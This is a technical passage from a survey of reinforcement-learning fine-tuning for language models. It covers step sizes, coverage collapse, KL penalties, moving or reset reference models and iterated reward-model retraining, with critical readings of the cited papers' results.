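Each figure comes from a single run. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the gap between GRPO and one-batch BOLT on the 8B model. The methods rank in the same order in every row, which is mildly reassuring. But the refreshed runs didn't have the same sampling budget as the one-batch runs, and nobody measured coverage or effective sample size. The starting models also solved between 48% and 92% of the problems, so the experiments barely test the weak-coverage case, where refreshing should matter most.

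The training curves are consistent with the idea that a single batch eventually stops improving the model. On the 0.6B model, one-batch BOLT peaked at 54.4% after 5,000 steps and fell to 51.8% by step 9,000, while the refreshed version kept improving until step 8,000. On the 9B model, one-batch BOLT returned to its starting accuracy on GSM8K.

On the 8B model, BOLT also beat the Refit baseline, which trained on the same kind of samples but used raw rewards as weights, by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on the harder MATH benchmark. Shu and colleagues attribute this to BOLT's correct target. It may also be because raw rewards give more total weight to prompts the model already solves, while BOLT's normalised weights give every prompt the same total weight. BOLT's clearest practical gain was speed, as training on GSM8K took 6.8 hours, compared with 45.4 for GRPO, because BOLT sampled and scored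 outside the training loop.

### How gradient ascent can lose the best response

BOLT always learns from the reference model's samples. Standard reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained, which creates a different problem. Huang and colleagues study this problem in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. They measure coverage by M, the average number of draws needed to get a top-scoring response. For one prompt, M is 1/p, where p is the probability of a top-scoring response.

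Their theorem concerns a single prompt and a required accuracy ε. The best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and probability 1/3. The other half of the probability is spread over about 1/ε responses with reward 0. Coverage is good, and 16 samples from the starting model contain the best response 95% of the time. Yet any REINFORCE run that gets within ε of the maximum reward and stays there must first pass through a model in which M is at least

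exp(1/(4√ε)) / 7

The number of gradient steps grows at least as fast. This holds with exact gradients, for every strength of KL penalty towards the starting model, and for any learning rate up to 1/5.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the runner-up starts out twice as likely as the best response, so ordinary gradient ascent initially pushes it up about twice as strongly. Probability moves away from the worthless responses and mostly to the runner-up. Throughout this phase, the best response has less than four times the total probability of the worthless ones, so its probability shrinks towards zero as theirs does. The expected reward rises the whole time, so the reward curve doesn't show this loss.

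In the second phase, the best response has to overtake the runner-up. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to M, because the best response's advantage is now at most 3ε and each update favours it only by that advantage multiplied by a tiny probability. Huang and colleagues call the whole phenomenon coverage collapse.

A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak. Its coefficient β can't be more than about 2.2ε if the optimum is to be within ε of the maximum reward. The pull on a response is β times the log of the factor by which its probability has fallen, so even a thousandfold drop produces a pull of at most about 15ε, while the reward differences that drive the first phase are close to 1.

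With ε = 0.001, the theorem implies that the probability of the best response falls from 17% to below 0.3%, and that training takes at least 680 steps at the highest learning rate. With ε = 0.0001, it takes at least 57 billion steps. The penalty helps, since without it the lower bound for ε = 0.001 is around 10²⁵ steps.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the exponential growth comes from having to distinguish two responses whose rewards differ by 3ε. With ε = 0.001, a run stuck on the second-best response still scores 0.997, and few reward models are accurate enough to make that difference meaningful. With ε = 0.01, the theorem adds no constraint, because its lower bound on M is below the starting value of 6.

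Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the gap between the top two rewards is large enough to matter. The best response has reward 1 and probability 1/16, the runner-up has reward 0.8 and probability 1/3, and a hundred others have reward 0. REINFORCE with a fixed reference model needed 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99, most of them on a long plateau. This delay is serious but not exponential. Both cases are toy problems with one prompt and a separate parameter for every response, so it is unknown how often language models run into anything similar.

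### Why resetting the reference helps

A strong penalty would keep the best response from vanishing, but with a fixed reference model it would also keep the run from approaching the maximum reward. Resetting the reference model between rounds removes this conflict. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps its target close and the probability ratios bounded, while the rounds together still add up to a large tilt.

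Huang and colleagues call this scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), because each round only has to come close to the exact mirror-descent step. Their main theorem covers any run of T rounds with step size η in which every new model satisfies

KL(new model ‖ exact target) ≤ 1 / (64 M T² log(eT))

where M is the value for the starting model. The final expected reward is then within log(2M)/(ηT) of the maximum, almost the same as for exact steps. For most prompts, no model along the way gives the top-scoring responses less than half of their starting probability. "Most" is at least 76% of prompts for 30 rounds, and the share rises slowly with more.

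This theorem doesn't depend on the kind of model, but it leaves open whether training can satisfy the condition with a reasonable number of gradient steps and samples. Huang and colleagues assume a softmax-linear model, in which the log probability of a complete response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to normalisation, and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The model can then represent every round's target exactly. For a simplified PPO with resets and no clipping, and with η set to one over a bound on the reward, the number of gradient steps grows as M/ε³, and the number of samples grows as M/ε³ times the number of features. Both grow polynomially, whereas the requirements of REINFORCE with a fixed reference can grow exponentially.

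The theory's assumptions differ greatly from the conditions in a real language model, whose features change during training. The theory also treats a response as a single choice with a single reward, whereas a real response is a long series of tokens, and small changes in each token's probability can multiply into a huge change in the probability of the whole response.

In the toy run with a reward gap of 0.2, reaching 0.99 took 7,364 gradient steps without resets, 2,911 with a reset every 100 steps, and 520 with a reset every 10. The target requires a total tilt of about 23.1, which takes 30 exact rounds at the step size of 0.78. With 100 steps per round, the run finished in its 30th round, so it must have solved each round almost perfectly. With 10 steps per round, it needed 52 rounds and achieved on average only a little over half of the intended tilt in each. That run missed the theorem's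 accuracy condition by a wide margin, but was still more than five times as fast as the run with 100 steps per round.

Huang and colleagues also tried resetting the reference model every five steps and after every step, and both were slower than resetting it every ten. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the reference model, so if the reference is reset after every gradient step, the penalty never acts and the method reduces to plain REINFORCE. They note that many training recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch. A recipe that also resets the reference for every batch gets little or no benefit from the penalty.

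In this analysis, clipping limits how much a few responses with large probability ratios can distort an estimate, without changing the target if the limits are wide enough. For rewards between −R and R and step size η, the narrowest limits that leave the target unchanged are exp(−2ηR) and exp(2ηR), so a smaller step size allows tighter clipping. Whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse is an open question.

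### How errors build up over many steps

The T² in the accuracy condition comes from errors that all point the same way. If a round misses its target by a KL divergence of δ, it can lower the probability p of the best response by a fraction of up to about √(2δ/p). Over T rounds these fractions can add up to T√(2δ/p), so to keep the sum below a constant, δ must be at most of order p/T². Errors in random directions would partly cancel, so the condition could be looser, but biases are more dangerous because they repeat in every round.

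The training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two language models from Moonshot AI, has one such bias. It fits the model by least squares to the log-probability changes of an exact step, η r(y) − log E[exp(η r)], but replaces the log-partition function, log E[exp(η r)], with η E[r]. This replacement is always too small, by about half the variance of ηr when η is small. If the model made the resulting target changes exactly, its probabilities would sum to more than one, so it can only fit them approximately.

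Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) solved for the compromise exactly in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. It is the optimum of the usual objective with an added penalty on the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in probability. This penalty punishes large increases in probability much more than the KL penalty does, and its effect is strongest on prompts with low pass rates.

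The actual tilt can be much smaller than that of an exact step. With correct-or-wrong rewards and η = 200, which Xu and colleagues use in their experiments, an exact step would tilt every prompt by 200. Solving their equations gives a tilt of only about 6.7 for a prompt with a 1% pass rate, which raises the pass rate to 89%, and about 101 for a prompt with a 50% pass rate. Different prompts therefore move by very different amounts, but each stays on its own tilting path because, with two reward values, the new model is still a tilt of the old one, whereas with graded rewards the update leaves the path.

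The approximation also makes the update depend less on which responses are sampled. If η = 20 and the pass rate is 1%, an exact step should lower the log probability of a wrong answer by 15.4. With 16 responses per prompt, estimating the log-partition function from the other 15 gives a drop of 0 when none of them is correct and 17.3 when one is. Using their mean reward instead gives a drop of 0 or 1.3. Xu and colleagues found that training with the sampled log-partition function was highly unstable and could collapse even at much smaller step sizes.

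They trained Qwen2.5-7B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. At its best settings, the Kimi-style update averaged 19.6% on the smaller model and 44.0% on the larger one, compared with 13.8% and 32.2% for GRPO. GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO, also averaged 44.0% on the larger model. Changing η fourfold on the smaller model and tenfold on the larger one moved the Kimi-style update's average by only about two points, with no clear trend on the smaller model. This would be expected if the implicit penalty sets the real step size, but each competition has only 30 problems, so small differences could be noise.

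Huang and colleagues treat the same approximation as a bias to reduce. Their guarantee for a Kimi-style algorithm requires a step size that shrinks with √ε, and its complexity grows as 1/ε^3.5 instead of 1/ε³. The two papers are compatible because whether the approximation is a problem depends on the goal. It is an error for someone who wants to reach a particular π∗, and smaller steps reduce it. But it can help someone with 16 samples per prompt who mainly wants training to remain stable, because it limits how far each step moves the model. In that case the settings are a poor guide to the total tilt, since the step sizes may add up to many times the actual amount.

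### Setting the step size in practice

Before choosing a step size, a developer can sample from the starting model and count the prompts that get at least one good response, because no step size can make up for a batch without any. For prompts that get none, the developer can draw more samples, use easier related prompts or start from a stronger model.

Computing exp(ηr) from each response's reward then gives the effective sample size for any candidate η, without any training. A reasonable rule is to take the largest step that keeps the effective sample size above half the batch size, though the threshold is a judgement call. The estimate is too high when the batch is missing the best responses. In the three-response example, leaving C out of the batch would raise the estimate for the jump to a = 4 from 6% to 29%.

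The steps needn't be equal. As the model improves, the rewards of its outputs become more alike, so the same η produces more even weights. In the example, a single step from 2 to 4 can replace the last two unit steps, with an effective sample size of 61%. Three rounds with step sizes 1, 1 and 2 therefore get as far as four rounds of size 1.

For the optimisation side, the bounds in Huang and colleagues' paper imply a rough optimum. For one prompt with exact gradients, combining their limit on the gradient steps per round with the number of rounds gives a total cost proportional to

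exp(z)(1 + z)/z

where z is η times a bound on the range of the reward. The minimum is at z ≈ 0.6. At z = 0.1 the cost is 2.5 times the minimum, at z = 5 it is 37 times, and at z = 10 about 5,000 times. These are upper bounds for a simplified model, so the exact numbers mean little. The lopsidedness is probably more reliable: a step that is too small wastes some rounds, while one that is too large can ruin the run.

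Each round needs enough gradient steps for the penalty to take effect, but not so many that effort is wasted on perfecting the fit to an intermediate target. Plotting the change in log probability against reward, as described for the tilting path, shows how much of the intended tilt a round achieved. If the slope is well below η, the developer can train longer or plan for more rounds. A wide scatter around the line is more worrying, because the next round will start from those errors.

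## Moving the reference model during training

Resetting the reference model lets each round use a strong penalty without capping the total change, which is the main argument for it in the theory of Huang and colleagues. Developers move the reference in two ways. They copy the current model's weights into it every so often, or they mix in a share m of the current weights at regular intervals:

new reference = (1 − m) × old reference + m × current model

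When m is small, the reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of recent models and trails the current model by roughly 1/m updates. Copying is the case m = 1, usually with long gaps between updates.

### How far the model can drift

Suppose that training follows the ideal flow, so that the model and the reference both lie on the tilting path, at levels a and b. With penalty β, the levels change at the rates

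da/dt = 1 − β(a − b)

db/dt = k(a − b)

where k is the speed of the averaging. The second equation treats averaging weights as if it were averaging log probabilities, which is reasonable for two models that are close together.

If k = 0, the reference is fixed and a approaches 1/β. If k is above zero, the gap between the model's level and the reference's settles at 1/(β + k), and both levels keep rising at the rate k/(β + k). With β = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the model reaches level 5.5 by t = 10, while a fixed reference keeps it just below 2. Copying the model into the reference every 2 units of time takes it to 6.3. With a moving reference, β controls the speed of the drift but doesn't limit how far it goes. Adding a second penalty of strength γ towards the starting model limits a to 1/γ, for any β and any k above zero.

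*EMA Policy Gradient* does a similar calculation for the weights themselves and finds that training is stable when the learning rate, multiplied by β and by the largest curvature of the KL divergence, stays below 2 − m. Above that limit, each correction overshoots the reference by more than the last. The limit is 2 for a fixed reference, so averaging with m = 0.01 barely lowers it, while m = 0.6 lowers it to 1.4.

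Elastic Reset is one of two early methods that pull the trained model itself back. It periodically replaces the model with a running average of its own weights, then resets that average to the starting model. It doesn't use the average as the reference for a penalty. Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 and reported higher reward with less drift on a translation game, a film-review task and a technical question-answering chatbot.

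On the ideal flow with no penalty, Elastic Reset limits the drift. If the average's memory is as long as the gap T between resets, the tilt settles into a cycle between T and 2T. But this requires the average to adapt slowly. If it adapted five times faster, the tilt could reach about 120T, which is too high to be a useful limit in practice.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) trained several copies of a model separately, each with a running average of its own weights as the reference. It then merged the copies' weights, moved the result part of the way back towards the model that began the round, and started the next round from there. On Google's Gemma models, this gave higher reward at a given KL. Each round keeps part of its gain, so the drift still has no limit over many rounds. Moving halfway back to the original starting model after each round would limit it. If each round adds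 a tilt of T, the total tilt would never go above 2T.

### Moving the reference with a fixed set of preferences

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied both kinds of update to DPO, which learns from stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They call the result TR-DPO. The reference matters in DPO because it determines how hard training pushes on each pair. The push is proportional to

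1 / (1 + exp(βg))

where g is how much the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen above their value in the reference. The push starts at one half and fades as g grows. A fresh copy sets g back to zero, so a pair that training had nearly finished with gets a full push again.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that DPO's weakening training signal lets probability shift to answers outside the preference pair. They tested this on a toy problem with nine possible sequences and one preference pair. DPO moved probability onto the other seven sequences, while both moving references raised the probability of the preferred one. In a dialogue test with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 also scored the TR-DPO models higher than DPO models at the same large KL divergence from the starting model. With exact training, moving the reference would be equivalent to lowering β, so these results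 suggest that the two methods follow different training paths in practice.

The best copying interval varied widely in the sweeps. KTO, in the third column, is a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad answers. The Pythia columns give the percentages of comparisons that the version with copying won and lost against the same method with a fixed reference. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

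| Steps between copies | DPO, Pythia 2.8B | KTO, Pythia 2.8B | DPO, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | 26.4 |
| 32 | – | – | 27.7 |
| 64 | 29.6 to 51.0 | 2.6 to 88.0 | 24.3 |
| 128 | 39.8 to 40.0 | 30.8 to 50.2 | 21.7 |
| 256 | 41.0 to 35.0 | 33.2 to 37.6 | 20.3 |
| 512 | 41.8 to 34.2 | 40.4 to 33.6 | – |
| 1,024 | 42.8 to 34.6 | 11.8 to 79.0 | – |
| Never | – | – | 18.2 |

Copying the current model into the reference model every 64 steps worsened results for Pythia but improved them for Llama 3. Copying more often than every 16 steps made training unstable, as did mixing 90% of the current model into the reference at every step. With m = 0.6 and β = 0.01, the model began to repeat words.

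The Llama 3 gain is the largest, but some of it probably reflects selection, because Gorbatovski and colleagues used the settings for their main comparison that scored best in a sweep on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, copying raised the score of the base version of Llama 3 from 15.9 to 20.2 but barely changed that of the instruction-tuned version (32.4 against 32.6).

The summarisation results are harder to explain. One pass over the 73,396 training pairs with a batch size of 128 takes about 573 steps, so copying every 512 steps produces a single copy near the end, after the learning rate has fallen by almost 90%. Yet for IPO, another relative of DPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model with this one late copy won 52.5% of its comparisons and lost 38.2%. Such a late change can hardly account for a 14-point lead, so differences between runs may explain much of it.

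### Best-of-n against a moving reference

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained a model to produce such answers in a single draw. If ties are rare, best-of-N multiplies the probability of each answer by about

N F(y)^(N−1)

where F(y) is the share of the reference's answers that score no higher than y. This is a tilt at level N − 1, with log F as the reward.

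If two answers are each the best of two, the better one is the best of four. A developer can therefore train towards best-of-2, make the result the new reference (Sessa and colleagues call it the anchor), and repeat. Ten exact rounds give best-of-1,024. The tilt roughly doubles with each round because each round measures F against a better reference. The KL of best-of-N from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows by about 0.69 with each later round and never levels off.

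In a test on news summaries with a T5 model, Sessa and colleagues moved the anchor every 1,000 steps. Runs with a fixed anchor and N = 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, while runs with a moving anchor kept improving. At the same KL, both kinds of run did about equally well, as the theory of exact steps predicts. The moving anchor's advantage was that it didn't require choosing N in advance or drawing 16 answers per prompt.

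They also compared averaging with copying on Gemma 7B. One run averaged with m = 0.02 at every step and the other copied the model every 50 steps, so the anchor moved at about the same speed in both. The reward rose equally fast, but averaging led to a much lower KL from the starting model. Averaging probably did better because it cancels some of the random movement in training, which adds KL without adding reward. In a separate test on Gemma 2B, an extra penalty for distance from the moving anchor slowed the drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. That penalty doesn't limit the total drift, because the anchor moves with the model.

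Google used this method for several released models, including Gemma 1.1. In the reported comparison, it beat ordinary KL-regularised training at all four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. The method also used a different reward and an extra supervised loss, so the improvement can't be attributed to the moving anchor alone.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

NVIDIA's ProRL recipe (2025) brought reference resets to long training runs on reasoning tasks. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the same method in detail in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours, with β = 0.0001. They copied the current model into the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule. At each reset, they also cleared the optimiser's stored averages.

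The training took eight runs. Scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply near the end of the first run, then improved again with the same settings after a reset. Later runs also added data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the number of samples per prompt and lengthened the context. Mathematics accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points overall and puzzle scores by 54.8, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. Nobody ran the same recipe without the resets, or reset the reference without clearing the optimiser. The summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, described earlier, isolate the effect of resets better.

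*Scaling Up RL* justifies the resets by noting that the KL term can come to dominate the loss. This is surprising at β = 0.0001, where the ideal limit on the tilt is 10,000. The way many reasoning recipes estimate the penalty may explain it. For each sampled token, they compute

w − log w − 1

where w is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model. If training has cut a token from 10% to 0.001% and the model happens to produce it, w is 10,000. Even after multiplying by β, the penalty on that one token is about 1, as large as a typical advantage. A batch with millions of tokens will contain some of these. Copying the current model into the reference brings every w back to 1.

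*EMA Policy Gradient* adds that this estimator correctly estimates the reverse KL on average, but that its gradient is that of the forward KL. Runs that use it therefore do not have π∗ as their target.

A later test in the same paper compares averaging with a fixed reference. In this test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions using a search engine. The figures are averages over seven question sets.

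| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| WARP | 10.6% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2% |
| GRPO, averaged reference | 34.8% |
| GRPO, averaged reference and better KL estimate | 42.3% |

The averaged reference contributed 3.6 of the 11.1 points gained over GRPO. The rest came from computing the penalty over the 32 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the sampled one. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA used, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The best setting in these experiments was m = 0.01 with an update every 10 steps, so the reference trailed the model by about 1,000 steps.

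The best runs also averaged the reference, so WARP's poor result isn't evidence against averaging. *EMA Policy Gradient* attributes the result to WARP's penalty, which sums the log-ratios over the whole response and penalises each token for all the tokens after it. This gives the correct gradient for the RLHF objective, but the sum is very noisy over a long chain of reasoning. WARP's good results came from shorter chat answers and a learned reward, and may not carry over to this kind of task.

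### Which model makes a good reference

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that the choice of reference matters more than most researchers assume. Developers often shrink a model by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and then run preference training with the small model as the reference. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviours. If a wanted behaviour is among them, the model seldom produces it, so the reward has few chances to reinforce it, and the penalty for moving away from the reference discourages the model from relearning it.

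The experiments compared distilling a model before preference training with doing the preference training first. In a toy world of eight clusters of points, the larger model covered six clusters and the distilled one three or four, and the goal was to concentrate on one chosen cluster. Across 20 runs per setting, preference training before distillation gave higher and less variable rewards with PPO, GRPO and DPO alike. Tests with small SmolLM2 language models of 360 and 135 million parameters gave the same ranking for reward.

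The missing samples are probably a bigger obstacle than the penalty. Cha and Cho note that the penalty on a behaviour becomes infinite as its reference probability goes to zero, but the logarithm grows slowly. With β = 0.1, raising a response from one in a million to 10% incurs a penalty of only about 1.15 units of reward. They also say that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference strongly favours the wrong answer, but this doesn't happen at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical and g is zero. The gradient can fade before the preferred answer overtakes the other, depending on β. If the reference favours the wrong answer by 1,000 to 1, the factor scaling the gradient is still about a third when the two answers become equally likely with β = 0.1, but about a thousandth with β = 1.

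The experiments also can't separate the effect of the reference from that of the starting model, because the same model played both roles, and the larger model had more capacity. A cleaner test would keep the starting model and change only the reference. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) comes closer by using the averaged weights of several fine-tuned models as the reference, which beat ordinary PPO on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

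All of these references stayed fixed, but the argument about lost behaviours also applies to moving ones. If noise in training cuts the probability of a good answer from 1% to 0.01%, the penalty would pull it back towards the original reference with a strength of 4.6β. If the developer then replaces the reference with a copy of the current model, that pull disappears, and the penalty resists the answer's recovery from then on.

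### Correcting the model's own outputs

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) drops the KL penalty towards a reference distribution and instead uses the starting model to edit the trained model's answers. The starting model receives the prompt and the answer, with instructions to repeat a good answer word for word and to make only small corrections to a bad one. Training adds a supervised loss on the edited answer, with a small weight, only if that answer has a higher reward than the original.

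With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on dialogue and programming problems, a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point and the reward levelled off. Without any constraint, training eventually collapsed. With the editor, both the reward and the distance from the starting model kept rising. The conditions favoured this result, because Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the KL penalty began to break down. They then tuned the penalty for stable training and used the same settings for their own method.

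In a further test on code, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 25.2% on four benchmarks before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO (a variant of GRPO) and 33.0% with the editor added. The last result is a relative improvement of about 13% over DAPO. The paper gives this improvement as 30.8%, but that is the improvement over the untrained model. The DAPO baseline also included a KL penalty, which DAPO's designers had removed from their method.

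The editor raised training time from 17.8 to 26.3 hours. It also gave the model a second attempt at each problem, and the model learned from the attempts that succeeded. Some of the gain may come from these extra examples. A comparison with DAPO, run for the same time with more samples, would help to settle this.

More seriously, if the model learns to exploit a flaw in the reward, the rule for accepting edits will reject a correction because it scores lower than the exploit. The method can catch broken code and incoherent text, which lower the reward, but it doesn't protect against reward over-optimisation or limit the total drift.

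### Choosing a schedule and recognising failure

Averaging is usually the safer default. With m = 0.02 at every step, the average takes in only about 18% of an error that lasts 10 steps, while a copy takes in all of it or none, depending on the timing. This protection is temporary, since the average takes in 87% of an error that lasts 100 steps. Copying is easier to control, because the developer can copy a checkpoint only if it passes testing. If validation scores fall, it is sensible to copy a checkpoint from before the fall, because otherwise the new reference will include the damage and the penalty will preserve it.

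How often to update the reference depends on how fast the model is learning, so an interval set in steps doesn't transfer well between setups. A reference that moves too slowly acts like a fixed one, and the reward stalls while the KL from the reference stays flat. The reward can also stall because the model finds no better answers or because the learning rate is too low. To check whether the reference is the cause, a developer can branch the run and reset only the reference in one branch, leaving the optimiser state unchanged so that it doesn't affect the result. If the reward starts rising again in that branch, the reference was limiting it.

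When the reference model moves too quickly, the penalty has little effect. The KL from the reference stays close to zero and looks healthy, while the KL from the starting model climbs and the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. A developer therefore needs to keep the starting model and measure the KL from it as well, because the KL from a moving reference doesn't show when to stop.

A stronger penalty towards a moving reference makes the steps smaller and reduces random movement, as in the Gemma 2B test, but it also slows progress. Removing the penalty altogether risks collapse, which *EMA Policy Gradient* found when training all the weights without one. If the penalty starts to dominate the loss, the developer can first check whether a few tokens with huge probability ratios are responsible. If so, a better estimator may fix the problem without moving the reference.

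Once an error has become part of the reference model, it is hard to detect, because the reward and the KL divergence from the reference can both look normal. The developer can check for such errors by comparing each new reference with the starting model on a fixed set of prompts, including some that call for rare but useful answers. If the new reference has lost useful behaviour, the developer can return to an earlier reference or add a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helps preserve the starting model's abilities but also limits how far training can change the model, so whether to use it depends on how much the developer trusts the reward.

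## Refreshing the reward or preference signal as the model changes

Updating the reference model during training lets a model move far from its starting point under a fixed reward. The further it moves, the less reliable the reward model becomes, because the reward model learned from people's comparisons of the starting model's answers. Refreshing the feedback means collecting comparisons of the current model's answers, or reweighting the old comparisons to better match those answers, and then retraining the reward model.

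### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

In the three-response example, suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from the starting model. Only about 25 of the pairs compare B with C, because C makes up 5% of the answers. The fitted reward gap between B and C has a standard error of about 0.29, even with the indirect evidence from comparisons with A. This error hardly matters at first, when most answers are A. At tilt level 4, almost every answer is B or C, and the tilt has multiplied the error by four, so a typical error changes the odds of C to B by a factor of three. With 1,000 pairs from the level-2 model, the standard error would be 0.11.

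More comparisons from the starting model would also shrink that error, but they can't help if the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences for all answers. Suppose people like answers of about 300 words, and the reward model can only add or subtract points in proportion to length. If the starting model writes about 100 words, longer answers tend to win, so the reward model learns that longer is better. That rule fails once answers grow well past 300 words, and more comparisons of short answers wouldn't correct it.

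In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general argument that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers is the best available fit for the first policy update, but usually not for later ones. Even unlimited comparisons and training may therefore fail to produce the best policy.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage. If e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, then the current model's average predicted reward differs from its average true reward by at most

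e × √(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the χ² divergence of the current model's answers from the training answers. The square root is an amplification factor, and it equals one over the square root of the effective share of the samples, the quantity used earlier to choose step sizes. A jump from level 0 to level 4 has an effective share of 6%, so the factor is 4.1. For each of the four unit steps it is 1.3 or less. With e = 0.1, the average reward could be wrong by 0.41 after the jump, but by only 0.13 after a unit step from a freshly trained reward model. The bound is nearly exact when the whole error falls on C. Overrating C by 0.45 gives an e of just 0.1 under the starting model, yet it inflates the average reward at level 4 by 0.41.

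For real language models, the bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. The factor is at least exp(KL/2), so a KL of 10 makes it at least 148, while the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is more useful as a guide to which data help. New comparisons can reduce this error by improving the reward model's fit or by bringing the training data closer to the current model, but testing the model on more prompts does not. Tang and colleagues don't derive a rule for dividing the budget, but their definition implies one. If a share m of the comparisons comes from the current model, on the same prompts, the factor can't exceed 1/√m. If that share is a quarter, the factor is at most 2, however old the other comparisons are.

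### Changing slowly enough for the feedback to keep up

Korbak also presented his Bayesian reading of RLHF in an Alignment Forum post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. A comment on the post gives the practical argument for the KL penalty mentioned earlier, that it keeps the model exploring and makes the policy change "slowly enough for the reward model to keep up". The commenter is probably Paul Christiano, who led early work on learning from human preferences, since another participant attributes a similar view to "Paul". The comment speculatively extends the argument to "a limited overseer human", whose judgement might also fail on unfamiliar outputs.

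The comment credits Jacob Hilton, a co-author of an early study of reward over-optimisation, with the point that many methods would work well enough for the moderate amounts of training common at the time. Another comment in the thread gives the example of well-tuned PPO, which can work without the KL penalty because its limits on each update already control how fast the model changes.

One respondent disagrees more deeply, doubting that people will ever give good feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth, and recommends staying close to existing data as protection against bad feedback. The disagreement is about whether to limit how fast the model changes, as a moving reference does, or how far it changes overall, as a fixed reference does. Slowing down helps only if someone uses the time to improve the feedback, because with a fixed reward model, exact training passes through the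 same models at any speed. The argument about feedback keeping pace with the model therefore supports moving the reference only when the feedback is refreshed too. If the feedback can't be improved, it is better to stay close to existing data.

Fresh feedback can also fail when the steps are too large. In the length example, suppose people label the latest answers in every round, and each update moves the average length toward 300 words by a fixed multiple of its distance from 300. With a multiple of 0.5, the average goes from 100 to 200, 250 and 275, and settles near 300. With a multiple of 2, it alternates between 100 and 500 forever, even though the labels are always accurate.

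*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) connects this problem to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data they are later tested on. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of the language model it was used to train leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining is known to converge to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. PPO does not guarantee that the change in outputs will be small. With β = 0.0001, the penalty used in the paper's experiments, changing the reward gap between two answers by 0.001 shifts their log-odds under the optimal policy by 10. Optimising less strongly against the reward between labelling rounds makes the outputs less sensitive to such changes, which is a mathematical form of the argument that the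 reward model should keep pace with the language model.

### The cycle of sampling, labelling and retraining

In each round, the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the latest model. People, or a model used in their place, choose the better answer in each pair. The developer then retrains the reward model, usually from the same base model each time, and trains the language model on the new reward. In the next round, the developer samples answers from this updated language model.

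Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this cycle at Anthropic, updating both the reward models and the policies about once a week. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains the reason: the starting model writes few very good answers, so a reward model trained on its outputs is poorly calibrated at high rewards. Meta's Llama 2 project (2023) also trained in successive rounds, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) says both projects showed that the approach can significantly improve performance. Neither project released all its data and training details, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from fresher labels and how much from having more of them.

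Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as widely adopted in industry. *RLHF Workflow* was written to give open-source developers their own recipe, including an iterative version of DPO. Reasoning training runs that use a program to check answers have no learned reward to go out of date as the model changes, although the model can still find loopholes in the checker.

### What to carry over between rounds

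Wolf and colleagues ran the cycle in simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a 70-million-parameter reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

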